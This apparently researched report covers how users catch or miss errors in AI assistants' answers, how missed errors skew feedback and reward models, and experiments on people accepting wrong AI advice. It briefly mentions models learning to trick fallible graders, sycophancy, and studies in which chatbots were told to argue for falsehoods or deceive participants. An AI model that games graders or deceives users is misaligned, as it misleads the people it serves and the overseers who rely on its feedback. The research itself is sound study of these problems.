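# How far AI errors depend on users to catch them, and how missed errors distort feedback

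## How errors in AI answers come to light, and what developers learn from users

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each run on a language model, a program that its developer trains first to predict the next word in a very large body of text and then to give answers that people find useful. Some of the answers are wrong, and the wrong ones are usually written as fluently as the right ones. False statements of this kind are commonly called "hallucinations". Researchers use the word for any false claim, for a claim that the cited source does not support, and for a guess where the answer should have been "I don't know", so two "hallucination rates" may measure very different things.

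Ordinary software often fails visibly, for example by crashing, but a false date in an AI's paragraph of history causes no visible failure. For many answers, the only reader is the user who asked, and people mostly ask about things they do not already know. Developers judge and train assistants partly by how users respond. A user who believes a false answer may leave satisfied, and the developer can then record that satisfaction as evidence that the answer was good.

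### From a false statement to a report

In June 2025 staff at Radio France, the French public broadcaster, asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini's answer quoted a Radio France segment as evidence. The segment was satire, the quoted wording differed from Radio France's transcript, and the link led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the material. The case comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study in which 22 of the union's public broadcasters tested assistants on news questions.

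Suppose an ordinary user had asked the same thing and received a false answer. To notice the error, the user would have had to click the link or know something about French radio comedy. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong answers that people recognise as wrong, and a *missed error* is a wrong statement that its reader does not recognise as wrong. A user who notices an error can press a thumbs-down button, type a correction or write a complaint. They can also close the window and look elsewhere, in which case the developer learns nothing. The *reporting rate* is the share of recognised errors that users signal to the developer. The developer may then add the conversation to a test set, use it in training, count it in a monthly total or never look at it.

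The number of reports is therefore the number of wrong answers multiplied by the catch rate and the reporting rate. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 wrong answers, and users catch 40% of them and report 10% of those they catch, so the developer receives 40 reports. Of the other 960 errors, users missed 600 and noticed 360 without reporting them. Records of real use also suggest that most failures draw no complaint. If a new model makes half as many errors, but they are harder to spot and the catch rate drops to 20%, reports fall from 40 to 10. Judging by reports, the developer would conclude that the model had become four times as reliable, when it had become twice as reliable.

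OpenAI uses some of the error reports it gets from users to test new models. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, the company collected ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, removed identifying details and had the new model answer. It counted how often the new answer contained any error and how often it repeated the one the user had flagged. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor on both counts. Earlier announcements give figures for the same kind of test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, and its whole responses were 18% less likely to contain an error. The second figure is smaller because a long answer with four false claims instead of six still contains an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* reports a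 37.3% reduction in inaccurate claims.

This is a sensible use of complaints, but it leaves out the kinds of error that users never notice, since the set contains only conversations in which somebody caught and reported an error. OpenAI warns that the absolute error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use. The comparison may also make the newer model look better than it is. To the extent that the flagged answers came from the older model, some of its failures were chance errors that would have disappeared if OpenAI had run it again.

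### What users' behaviour tells a developer

Explicit complaints are a small part of what developers can collect. The main signals are these:

| Signal | What the developer records | What a missed error leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating | A click on thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer | No click, or a thumbs-up |
| Side-by-side comparison | Which of two answers to the same question a person judges better | A vote for the false answer, if it reads better |
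| Correction in conversation | A message such as "that's not right", or the same question again | Nothing; the conversation moves on |
| A/B test | Differences between randomly chosen groups of users who get different versions of the assistant | Behaviour that looks like satisfaction |
| Usage figures | Return visits, length of use, switches to another model | An ordinary visit |

Users normally say what was wrong only when they correct the answer. A thumbs-down may mean that the answer was false, that it was too long, or that the assistant refused to help.

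A *deployment metric* is a figure from live use, such as the share of thumbs-up ratings or the rate of return visits. Such figures can shape a product directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router in ChatGPT's GPT-5, which sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI trained the router continuously on when users switched models, which responses they preferred and "measured correctness", but does not give the relative weights of these signals. A user who has missed an error has no reason to switch models, so only measured correctness could reflect the error.

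A/B tests can also measure things other than user approval, because the developer gives different versions to different groups of users and can measure whatever it likes in each group. OpenAI used early A/B tests of GPT-5 to measure sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in a random sample of responses. Without relying on user complaints, it found that sycophancy was 69% less prevalent among free users and 75% less prevalent among paying users than with GPT-4o, the older model.

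Comparisons between answers matter more than the other kinds of feedback because they feed *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard method of turning a raw language model into an assistant. People look at two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is better, and their choices form the *preference data*. The developer then trains a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score r that predicts those choices. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a one-point lead for A means about 73%. The assistant then produces answers to many prompts, most of which no person reads. The reward model scores these answers, and training makes the assistant more likely to give the kinds that score highly. The formula has no term for truth, so accuracy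 raises an answer's score only to the extent that the people comparing answers could recognise it and cared about it. When they missed an error, they may have preferred the false answer, and the reward model is trained to predict that choice too.

Developers also train on other rewards. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used that score in training. Such rewards can also teach the wrong behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick "fallible graders", because doing so successfully earns a high reward. User ratings also misled training in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

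### Errors found without the user

Errors can also be found without relying on users. The cheapest way is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with *reference answers*, which the test's makers know to be correct. One current benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, covers factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. After the October 2026 update, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, got the most questions right, 68%, and had a net score of 46, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It was therefore wrong on about 22% of the whole test. That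 is roughly two-thirds of the 32% it did not get right, which is its hallucination rate.

Models that know about equally much can differ in how often they guess. On SimpleQA, a set of some 4,000 hard factual questions with short answers, OpenAI found that its small model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong without web access. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer about half the time. This matters more to users than the two-point drop in accuracy, because they know to look elsewhere when a model declines but get no warning when it guesses. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes the guessing to the tests, since a model scores best by attempting every question if a wrong answer is marked no lower than a blank. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also criticizes scoreboards that reward lucky guesses.

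Outsiders can also test a finished product with benchmark questions. The New York Times asked the startup Oumi to test AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, on questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. According to TechSpot's report of the newspaper's figures, Oumi analysed 4,326 searches and found 85% of the overviews accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the startup's own account, covers 1,609 of the Gemini 3 searches. In these, 91% of the overviews gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both models, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, while the share of overviews both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

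Google objected that people do not search for the kinds of things SimpleQA asks about, and that the benchmark contains mistakes. The mistakes probably matter little, since Webb notes that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on Google's own corrected subset. The objection about what people search for is fair when applied to the press's extrapolations. TechSpot repeats an estimate of more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour, calculated by multiplying Google's total search volume by an error rate of about 10%. That assumes that every search produces an AI overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as questions picked to be difficult.

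A developer can avoid the problem of unrealistic questions by using its own traffic. OpenAI has done so, with an automated fact-checker in place of reference answers. For GPT-5 it took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, had several models answer them with web browsing switched on, and had another language model, also with web access, look for factual errors. The chart OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the results:

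| Model | Claims that were incorrect | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |

By OpenAI's own count, the models that GPT-5 replaced in August 2025 were making a major factual error in about one response in five. Humans who assessed the same claims agreed with the checker 75% of the time, and OpenAI's inspection of the disagreements suggested that the checker tended to find more real errors than the humans did. People therefore seem to miss some errors even when their task is to judge single claims.

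By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking, again with browsing, had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* cautions that the models used to detect the errors may make errors themselves. The GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 has no comparable rate for representative traffic; its section on hallucinations relies on conversations that users flagged. The earlier measurements came from tests without users, so they show how often answers are wrong but not how often users catch the errors.

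Expert audits examine answers in more depth but cover fewer of them. For the EBU study, journalists assessed 2,709 answers that broadcasters had collected in May and June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. This widely repeated figure includes more than false answers, since the most common problem was sourcing (31%), and 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems. Even 20% is far higher than OpenAI's later figure of under 1% for current events, but OpenAI counted individual claims rather than whole answers, and it used a newer reasoning model and an automated judge. The broadcasters also asked the assistants to use particular outlets as sources, which few users do. Perhaps most tellingly, the assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

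Some errors surface only after someone publishes them and an outsider reads the text. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on reality.

### Where the user is the last check

These methods leave many answers unchecked. A benchmark needs settled answers, but many questions have no settled answer or have one that changes weekly. In the EBU study, journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An automated checker with web access can look up a tax rule, but it can't determine whether a user described their symptoms fully or whether a sales figure the assistant explained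 was the right one to take from the company's books. Experts can audit a few thousand answers in a season, and third parties never see the advice that someone reads in private and soon acts on.

Even for questions that a machine could check, developers run their tests on samples. The tests measure how often answers are wrong, but nobody tells the people who read those wrong answers. Popular Science quotes a line in Google's overviews saying that AI can make mistakes and that readers should double-check. The easiest way to do so is to open the links, but in Webb's data the cited pages supported roughly half of the claims in incorrect overviews, compared with about 68% in correct ones. A reader who followed the links from a wrong answer would therefore often have found a page that seemed to support it.

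## Experiments on how often people accept wrong AI answers

To measure how often people catch AI errors, researchers must know which answers are wrong before anyone reads them. They usually plant the errors, either by instructing a chatbot to give people a false answer or by showing them one recorded earlier, and count how often people accept it. Four research teams published such experiments in 2026, with about 6,500 participants in total. When a chatbot argued for a false answer, between 21% and 96% of people accepted it, depending mainly on how much they already knew and what they had learned about the chatbot's track record.

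### Advisers with a known track record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed questions with an adviser told to argue for a particular answer. Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Participants got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

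In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and its instructions allowed it to make false statements. The researchers told participants that the adviser might not always be correct and to think critically. They did not pay participants for right answers or allow them to look anything up.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the participant's group, it argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how often people switched answers.

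In the first experiment, 123 students saw the true answer after every conversation, and the fifth question was one they had been very unsure about. They switched answers 95% of the time if the adviser had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in half of them and 61% if it had always been wrong. Unsure people sometimes change their minds without any advice, so the researchers compared these rates with a chance rate of (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's initial confidence written as a fraction. The chance rate here averaged 40%, well below the switching rate even for advisers that had always been wrong. About half the participants received false advice on the fifth question, and they were no better at resisting it. Of them, 82% switched, compared with 76% of those who received true advice, a difference that could easily be chance.

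The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students, who never saw the true answers. The adviser's track record then made no difference. They switched 90% of the time for the adviser that had always been right, 88% for the one right half the time and 89% for the one always wrong.

The third experiment, with 420 students, is the most informative about missed errors because the adviser's last answer was always false. The researchers randomly chose which students would see the true answers along the way. The fifth and last conversation was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Among students who saw the true answers, 67% gave up their own right answer if the adviser had been right all four times before, and 21% did if it had been wrong all four times. Among students who never saw them, 38% gave up their answer after the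 adviser had been right four times and 48% after it had been wrong four times, a difference that could be due to chance.

Seeing the correct answers cut acceptance of the bad adviser's errors from 48% to 21%, but raised acceptance of the good adviser's errors from 38% to 67%. Everyone counted in that 67% had switched from a true answer to a false one. The feedback taught people how reliable the adviser had been, which is no help when a reliable adviser is wrong. Each group had only about 50 people, so the figures are rough. Commercial assistants are right much more often than not, so a user who checks a few answers and finds them all correct may be more likely to accept the next mistake.

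Participants in the third experiment were also more likely to accept the false answer if they talked to the chatbot. Across all conditions, 42% of them accepted it, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message giving "the correct answer", with no reasons and no chance to ask questions.

People can accept an answer without trusting its source. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 on a seven-point reliability scale, yet 61% took its answer. A similar gap appeared in the third experiment among people who never saw the true answers. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they gave way 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% if it was not, so they resisted many false claims. Yet in the last conversation they were about as ready to follow an adviser that had been wrong four times as one that had been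 right. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

### Chatbots against human advisers, and when the truth had an advantage

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Some participants had GPT-5 as their adviser and others had another participant. Both kinds of adviser were told to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone saw the true answers. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. Those totals include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the person from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the gap was wider, with 83% ending up agreeing with GPT-5 and 50% with human advisers.

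The human advisers were not experts. They had just taken the same test, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. GPT-5 wrote messages about four times as long as theirs and used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. The result therefore does not show that people would trust a chatbot over a physicist. It also does not depend on people mistaking the chatbot for a person, since 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 correctly judged afterwards that it was an AI.

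Human advisers found false claims harder to defend than true ones, which might give people some protection. People switched 65% of the time when the human argued for the truth and 33% when the human argued for a falsehood. With GPT-5, the rates were 78% and 63%, a smaller difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. A chatbot was more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood, but how much more depended on how sure people had been beforehand. The difference was about one percentage point at 50% confidence and about 17 points at 90%. Almost all of it came from people who had been right, whose predicted chance of giving in to a falsehood fell from 82% at middling confidence to 60% at high confidence.

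This protection rarely applies. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Someone who is confidently wrong has no correct belief to check a false statement against, and is likely to accept one that agrees with them. Participants who rated themselves as experienced in physics, logic or probability were no harder to mislead.

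### Puzzles where the error is tempting

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people decide whether to consult the AI. Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked through seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the right answer is five. Participants could open a chat window running GPT-4o next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation either way.

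In Study 1, held in a university laboratory, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident overall (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose.

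The 80% figure needs two qualifications. First, it covers only puzzles on which people had opened the chat, as Shaw stressed in Dolan's (2026) report on the study, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*. Across all the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer ready, people saw and accepted that answer about 42% of the time. Second, many people make the planted error unaided. Access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 points over all puzzles. If the whole loss came from the 53% of puzzles on which people opened the chat, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points. By that estimate, roughly a third of the people who accepted the wrong answer would otherwise have been right. The rest also missed the chatbot's error, but they would have been wrong anyway, so the chatbot confirmed their mistake rather than causing it.

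Press reports often give a different figure. Orland, in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*, a report for Ars Technica, wrote that people accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Both numbers come from the paper and pool its three experiments. They include people in Study 2 who had only 30 seconds per puzzle, and people in Study 3 who earned money for right answers and learned at once whether they had been right. The Study 3 group was much better at rejecting wrong advice, which lowered the average acceptance rate. In the remaining 7.1% of cases, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one. If rejecting a false answer counts as catching it, the pooled catch rate is about 27%, and the rate in Study 1 is about 20%.

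Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own reasoning. In "cognitive offloading", by contrast, a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about it. The distinction is reasonable, but the researchers could not observe how closely people scrutinised the answers. They counted every accepted wrong answer as surrender and every successful rejection as offloading, so a person who read the explanation carefully, tried to check it and failed would count as having surrendered. The data show that people usually accepted the errors, but they are much weaker evidence of how hard those people had thought.

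### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

People who doubt an answer can also say that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people always had that option. They answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and some could ask an AI for help. The researchers chose these questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. After the first experiment, they stopped running the model live and showed participants wrong answers it had given earlier.

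Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports the most widely circulated results together. Access to the AI cut "I don't know" from 44% of answers to 3%, lowered accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, but no single group of people showed all three changes. The drop in "I don't know" answers comes from Study 1b, which had 310 participants. The accuracy figures average the unpaid groups of Studies 2 to 4. The researchers measured confidence only in Study 2, where "I don't know" fell from 17% to 1%, and they suspect that asking people to rate their confidence had encouraged guessing. Still, people declined to answer less often with AI every time, with rates between 1% and 8%, compared with 17% to 44% without it.

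Study 4 most closely resembles the AI summaries that now appear above search results, because the wrong answer appeared beside every question whether people wanted it or not. Without AI, and with no money at stake, people declined to answer 35% of the time, were right 27% of the time and were wrong 38% of the time. With the AI's answer on the screen, they declined 1% of the time, were right 7% of the time and were wrong about 92% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong answers repeated the AI's, and some people may have ignored it and guessed badly. But the share of right answers fell by three-quarters, so the advice must have done more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Many people who would have remembered or guessed the detail correctly gave a wrong answer instead.

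A person who says "I don't know" may keep looking and discover the mistake, but someone who has accepted the assistant's answer and feels sure of it is much less likely to do so.

### Money and feedback

Two of the teams tested whether people catch more errors when they are paid for accuracy. In Study 3, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the ordinary group. They also followed right advice slightly more often, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

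In Studies 2 to 4, Marcoccia and colleagues offered some participants money but no feedback. These participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Among people with AI advice, payment raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. The share of "I don't know" answers rose by at most six percentage points. Under this payment rule, answering is worth it only for someone with a better than even chance of being right, so most of these participants were losing money by repeating the AI's errors. On the averages from Study 4, a person who saw the AI's answers would lose about 39 cents over six questions, against a base fee of 30 pence, while a person without AI would lose about four cents.

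Feedback seems to reduce acceptance of wrong answers more than small payments do. In the third experiment of Jones and colleagues, where nobody was paid for accuracy, showing people the correct answers more than halved how often they accepted advice from the adviser that was always wrong. But this comparison between feedback and payments is across different tasks, and Shaw and Nave gave the same people both, so their experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Feedback is also harder to provide outside a laboratory, because a user who could see the correct answer after every question would have little need for the assistant.

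### One bad round after two good ones

In the experiments so far, people could not easily check the AI against a source. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, put the source on the same screen. They asked 917 people from the United States and Britain nine questions each about short news and history videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Everyone could watch the videos, and two of the three groups could also ask an assistant running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had access to the videos. For one of those two groups, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds, then gave plausible false answers in the third without warning. The researchers confirmed that over 90% of its answers in that round were wrong.

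How far accuracy fell depended on whether people had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. Among those who had not, accuracy in the third round fell to around 20%, about 30 points below that of people without AI who had not watched it either. Those who had watched it lost 9 points on the short videos and 5 on the long ones. In the third round, people skipped the video for 45% of answers about short videos and 60% of those about long ones. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in all conditions.

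A few people became suspicious. For short videos, the share of answers where people asked the AI and then watched the relevant passage rose from 7.9% with the helpful assistant to 15.7% with the deceiving one. For long videos, it rose from 9.9% to 13.8%. The deceiving assistant also no longer saved people time on short videos. Comparing people who watched with those who didn't probably overstates the effect of watching, because participants chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful in general. But the result fits the other evidence that people caught errors mostly when they already had the true answer from somewhere else.

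### The results side by side

The table gives rates for wrong advice only, except where it states otherwise.

| Experiment | People and task | Source of the wrong answer | How often people accepted it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, experiment 1 | 123 students; science and logic questions they were unsure of; true answers shown | GPT-4.5 told to argue for it | 82% | Rose from 21% to 76% (true and false advice together) |
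| Jones and colleagues, experiment 3, true answers shown | 106 students; question they were most confidently right about | GPT-4.5 told to argue for it | 67% after four right answers, 21% after four wrong ones | 95% before; 81% after, across the whole experiment |
| Jones and colleagues, experiment 3, true answers not shown | 97 students; same task | Same | 38% after four right answers, 48% after four wrong ones | As above |
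| Jones and colleagues, experiment 4 | 263 adults; questions they were confident about; true answers shown | GPT-5 or another participant, told to argue for it | 63% from GPT-5, 33% from a human | 90% before, 78% after (true and false advice together) |
| Shaw and Nave, study 1 | 238 people with a chatbot; reasoning puzzles | GPT-4o with hidden instructions | 80% once they had opened the chat | 77%, against 65% without AI |
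| Shaw and Nave, study 3 | 450 people; same puzzles | Same | 80%; 58% with money and feedback | 82% with AI, 78% without |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, study 4, no money at stake | Part of a sample of 853; film details | Recorded errors, always on screen | Not reported; 92% of answers wrong, against 38% without AI | Not measured; 76 against 30 in study 2 |
| Møller and colleagues, third round | One group out of 917 people; questions about videos | Gemini 3 Flash told to deceive | Not reported; about 80% of answers wrong if people had not watched the passage | About 4.5 out of 5 |

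### How the designs affect the catch rate

These rates do not apply directly to ordinary use. Shaw described his experiments to Dolan as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI. Some design features understate how well people normally catch errors, and others overstate it.

The choice of questions lowers the measured catch rate. Jones and colleagues began with the questions that each person knew least about, Shaw and Nave planted the mistake that people tend to make on their puzzles, and Marcoccia and colleagues searched for film details that a weak model would get wrong. Newer models answered most of the film questions correctly, though all three tested were wrong about which car one character drives. In normal use, people would ask more questions whose answers they could partly judge. But people mostly ask assistants about things they do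 not know, so the hard questions may be less unusual than they look.

Bans on outside sources also make people more likely to accept wrong answers. Jones and colleagues excluded participants who admitted looking things up, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other aids. Lifting the ban might help less than expected, because in the video study the source was one click away and people checked the deceiving assistant against the right passage only about 15% of the time. Low stakes probably matter more. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine has more reason to check than someone answering a ten-cent question about the colour of a football shirt, and even small rewards reduced acceptance somewhat. People with nothing to lose may also enter an answer they doubt, and the researchers then count the error as missed even though the person half suspected it.

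In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, the chatbot was also trying to persuade. An ordinary assistant that has made a mistake has no instruction to defend it and may back down when the user objects. On the other hand, errors that a chatbot is instructed to make can be clumsy. The chatbots abandoned their assigned position in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a falsehood, including more than half of those about how fast a sourdough starter grows. Assistants' unprompted mistakes may be harder to spot, because they tend to occur where reliable information is scarce for both the model and the user.

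The high rate of planted errors probably raises the measured catch rate. The AI in these experiments was wrong in between a third and all of its answers, except in groups deliberately given a reliable one. By OpenAI's measurements, its better model of August 2025 made a major factual error in about one response in twenty. People who keep seeing errors have more chances to become suspicious, especially if they are shown the truth afterwards, which hardly ever happens in real life. People did badly in the conditions that were most realistic in this respect, where the AI was right for a while and then wrong. In these conditions, 67% gave up a right answer they had been sure of, and those who had not watched the video were wrong about 80% of the time.

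Participants also knew which claim to check, because they had to answer one question at a time. In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, they had already committed to an answer that the adviser then contradicted, which was a strong warning of a possible error. By contrast, someone who asks an assistant for a page on the history of a town gets dozens of claims, usually has no prior opinion on most of them and never has to say which ones they believe.

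People would research important decisions anyway, so the experiments' low stakes and bans on looking things up probably make them overstate how often people accept wrong answers about such decisions. I expect they understate it for quick factual questions, because few people look those up and everyday use lacks the experiments' warnings. None of the four teams followed people for longer than a single session, so the rates are weak evidence of how someone behaves after using the same assistant every day for a year and rarely knowing it to be wrong.

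## Experiments on why people stop checking

Psychologists began studying why people stop checking machines long before chatbots existed, mostly in aviation, where automated systems are usually right. They use the term *automation complacency* for checking a machine's output less because it has usually been right. *Automation bias* is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a pilot who looks at the fuel gauge less often after years of reliable warnings from the flight computer is complacent. If the pilot then misses a leak because the computer gave no warning, the pilot has shown automation bias.

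### Mistakes with a cockpit aid

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested whether an automated aid makes people miss things they would otherwise see. Eighty students worked through a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six more.

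An *error of omission* is missing an event because the aid did not announce it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. An *error of commission* is following a wrong instruction from the aid. Students with the aid made an average of 3.92 of these errors out of a possible six, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

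Participants thought the aid was fallible. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. But those who made more errors of either kind were more likely to agree that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map.

Students who used the aid still did better overall, handling an average of 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.7 for those without it. On Skitka's figures, the aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on events where it was right and lowered accuracy by about 52 points where it was wrong. If those effects held at other failure rates, the aid would have lowered overall accuracy only when it failed on more than about one event in five.

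Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias and concluded that attention explains much of each. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias occurs in both individuals and teams, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

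All of this evidence comes from older automation, and reading an assistant's answer is different from flying a plane. The reader may well be working on a report with a deadline, and has no gauge on the screen that is certain to be right.

The distinction between commission and omission also applies to AI answers. A false statement in an answer can lead to an error of commission, and most experiments on AI advice have tested errors of that kind. An answer about a medicine that leaves out a dangerous interaction can lead to an error of omission, which is harder to catch because the answer contains no false sentence to doubt. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence on omissions by a language model that also takes images. People looked for visual defects in video games. When the model had overlooked a defect, people using it were right 24.6%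 of the time, compared with 34.8% for people working alone. People who used the model and also had detailed information about the defects were right 35.7% of the time, so knowing what to look for seems to have made up for the model's omissions. When the model reported defects that weren't there, accuracy was low in every group, including people working alone, probably because those images were confusing with or without AI.

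### When errors are rare

People who search for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In the best-known experiment, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. Cutting the share of images that contained the target from 50% to 1% raised the share of targets missed from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists, American airport screeners, and drivers looking for road hazards. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the share of cases with a target well below 1% in cancer screening and baggage checks.

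People who keep finding nothing may start to miss targets because they become readier to answer "nothing there" or because their minds drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering.

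The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including pairing two searchers and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only change that helped people find more of the rare targets was adding occasional bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also led them to report more targets that weren't there.

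By Wolfe's figures, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, but fewer in total. A person who looked at 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets at the higher rate and 3 of 10 at the lower one. If something similar holds for AI answers, users of a more accurate assistant would miss fewer errors overall but a larger share of them. The number of error reports a developer receives would then fall faster than the number of errors.

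A search of the research literature found no test of whether the prevalence effect holds for assistants' answers. That it does is plausible but uncertain, because people in these experiments knew what the target looked like and had no task except to find it. A false date looks just like a true one, and most people read an answer to learn something rather than to look for mistakes.

Researchers have begun to study the effect in people who label data for AI training. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) raises a problem with having several people label each item to cancel out individual mistakes. If all of them are used to seeing few positive cases, they will tend to miss the same kinds of case, and a majority vote will not recover them.

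### What a check costs

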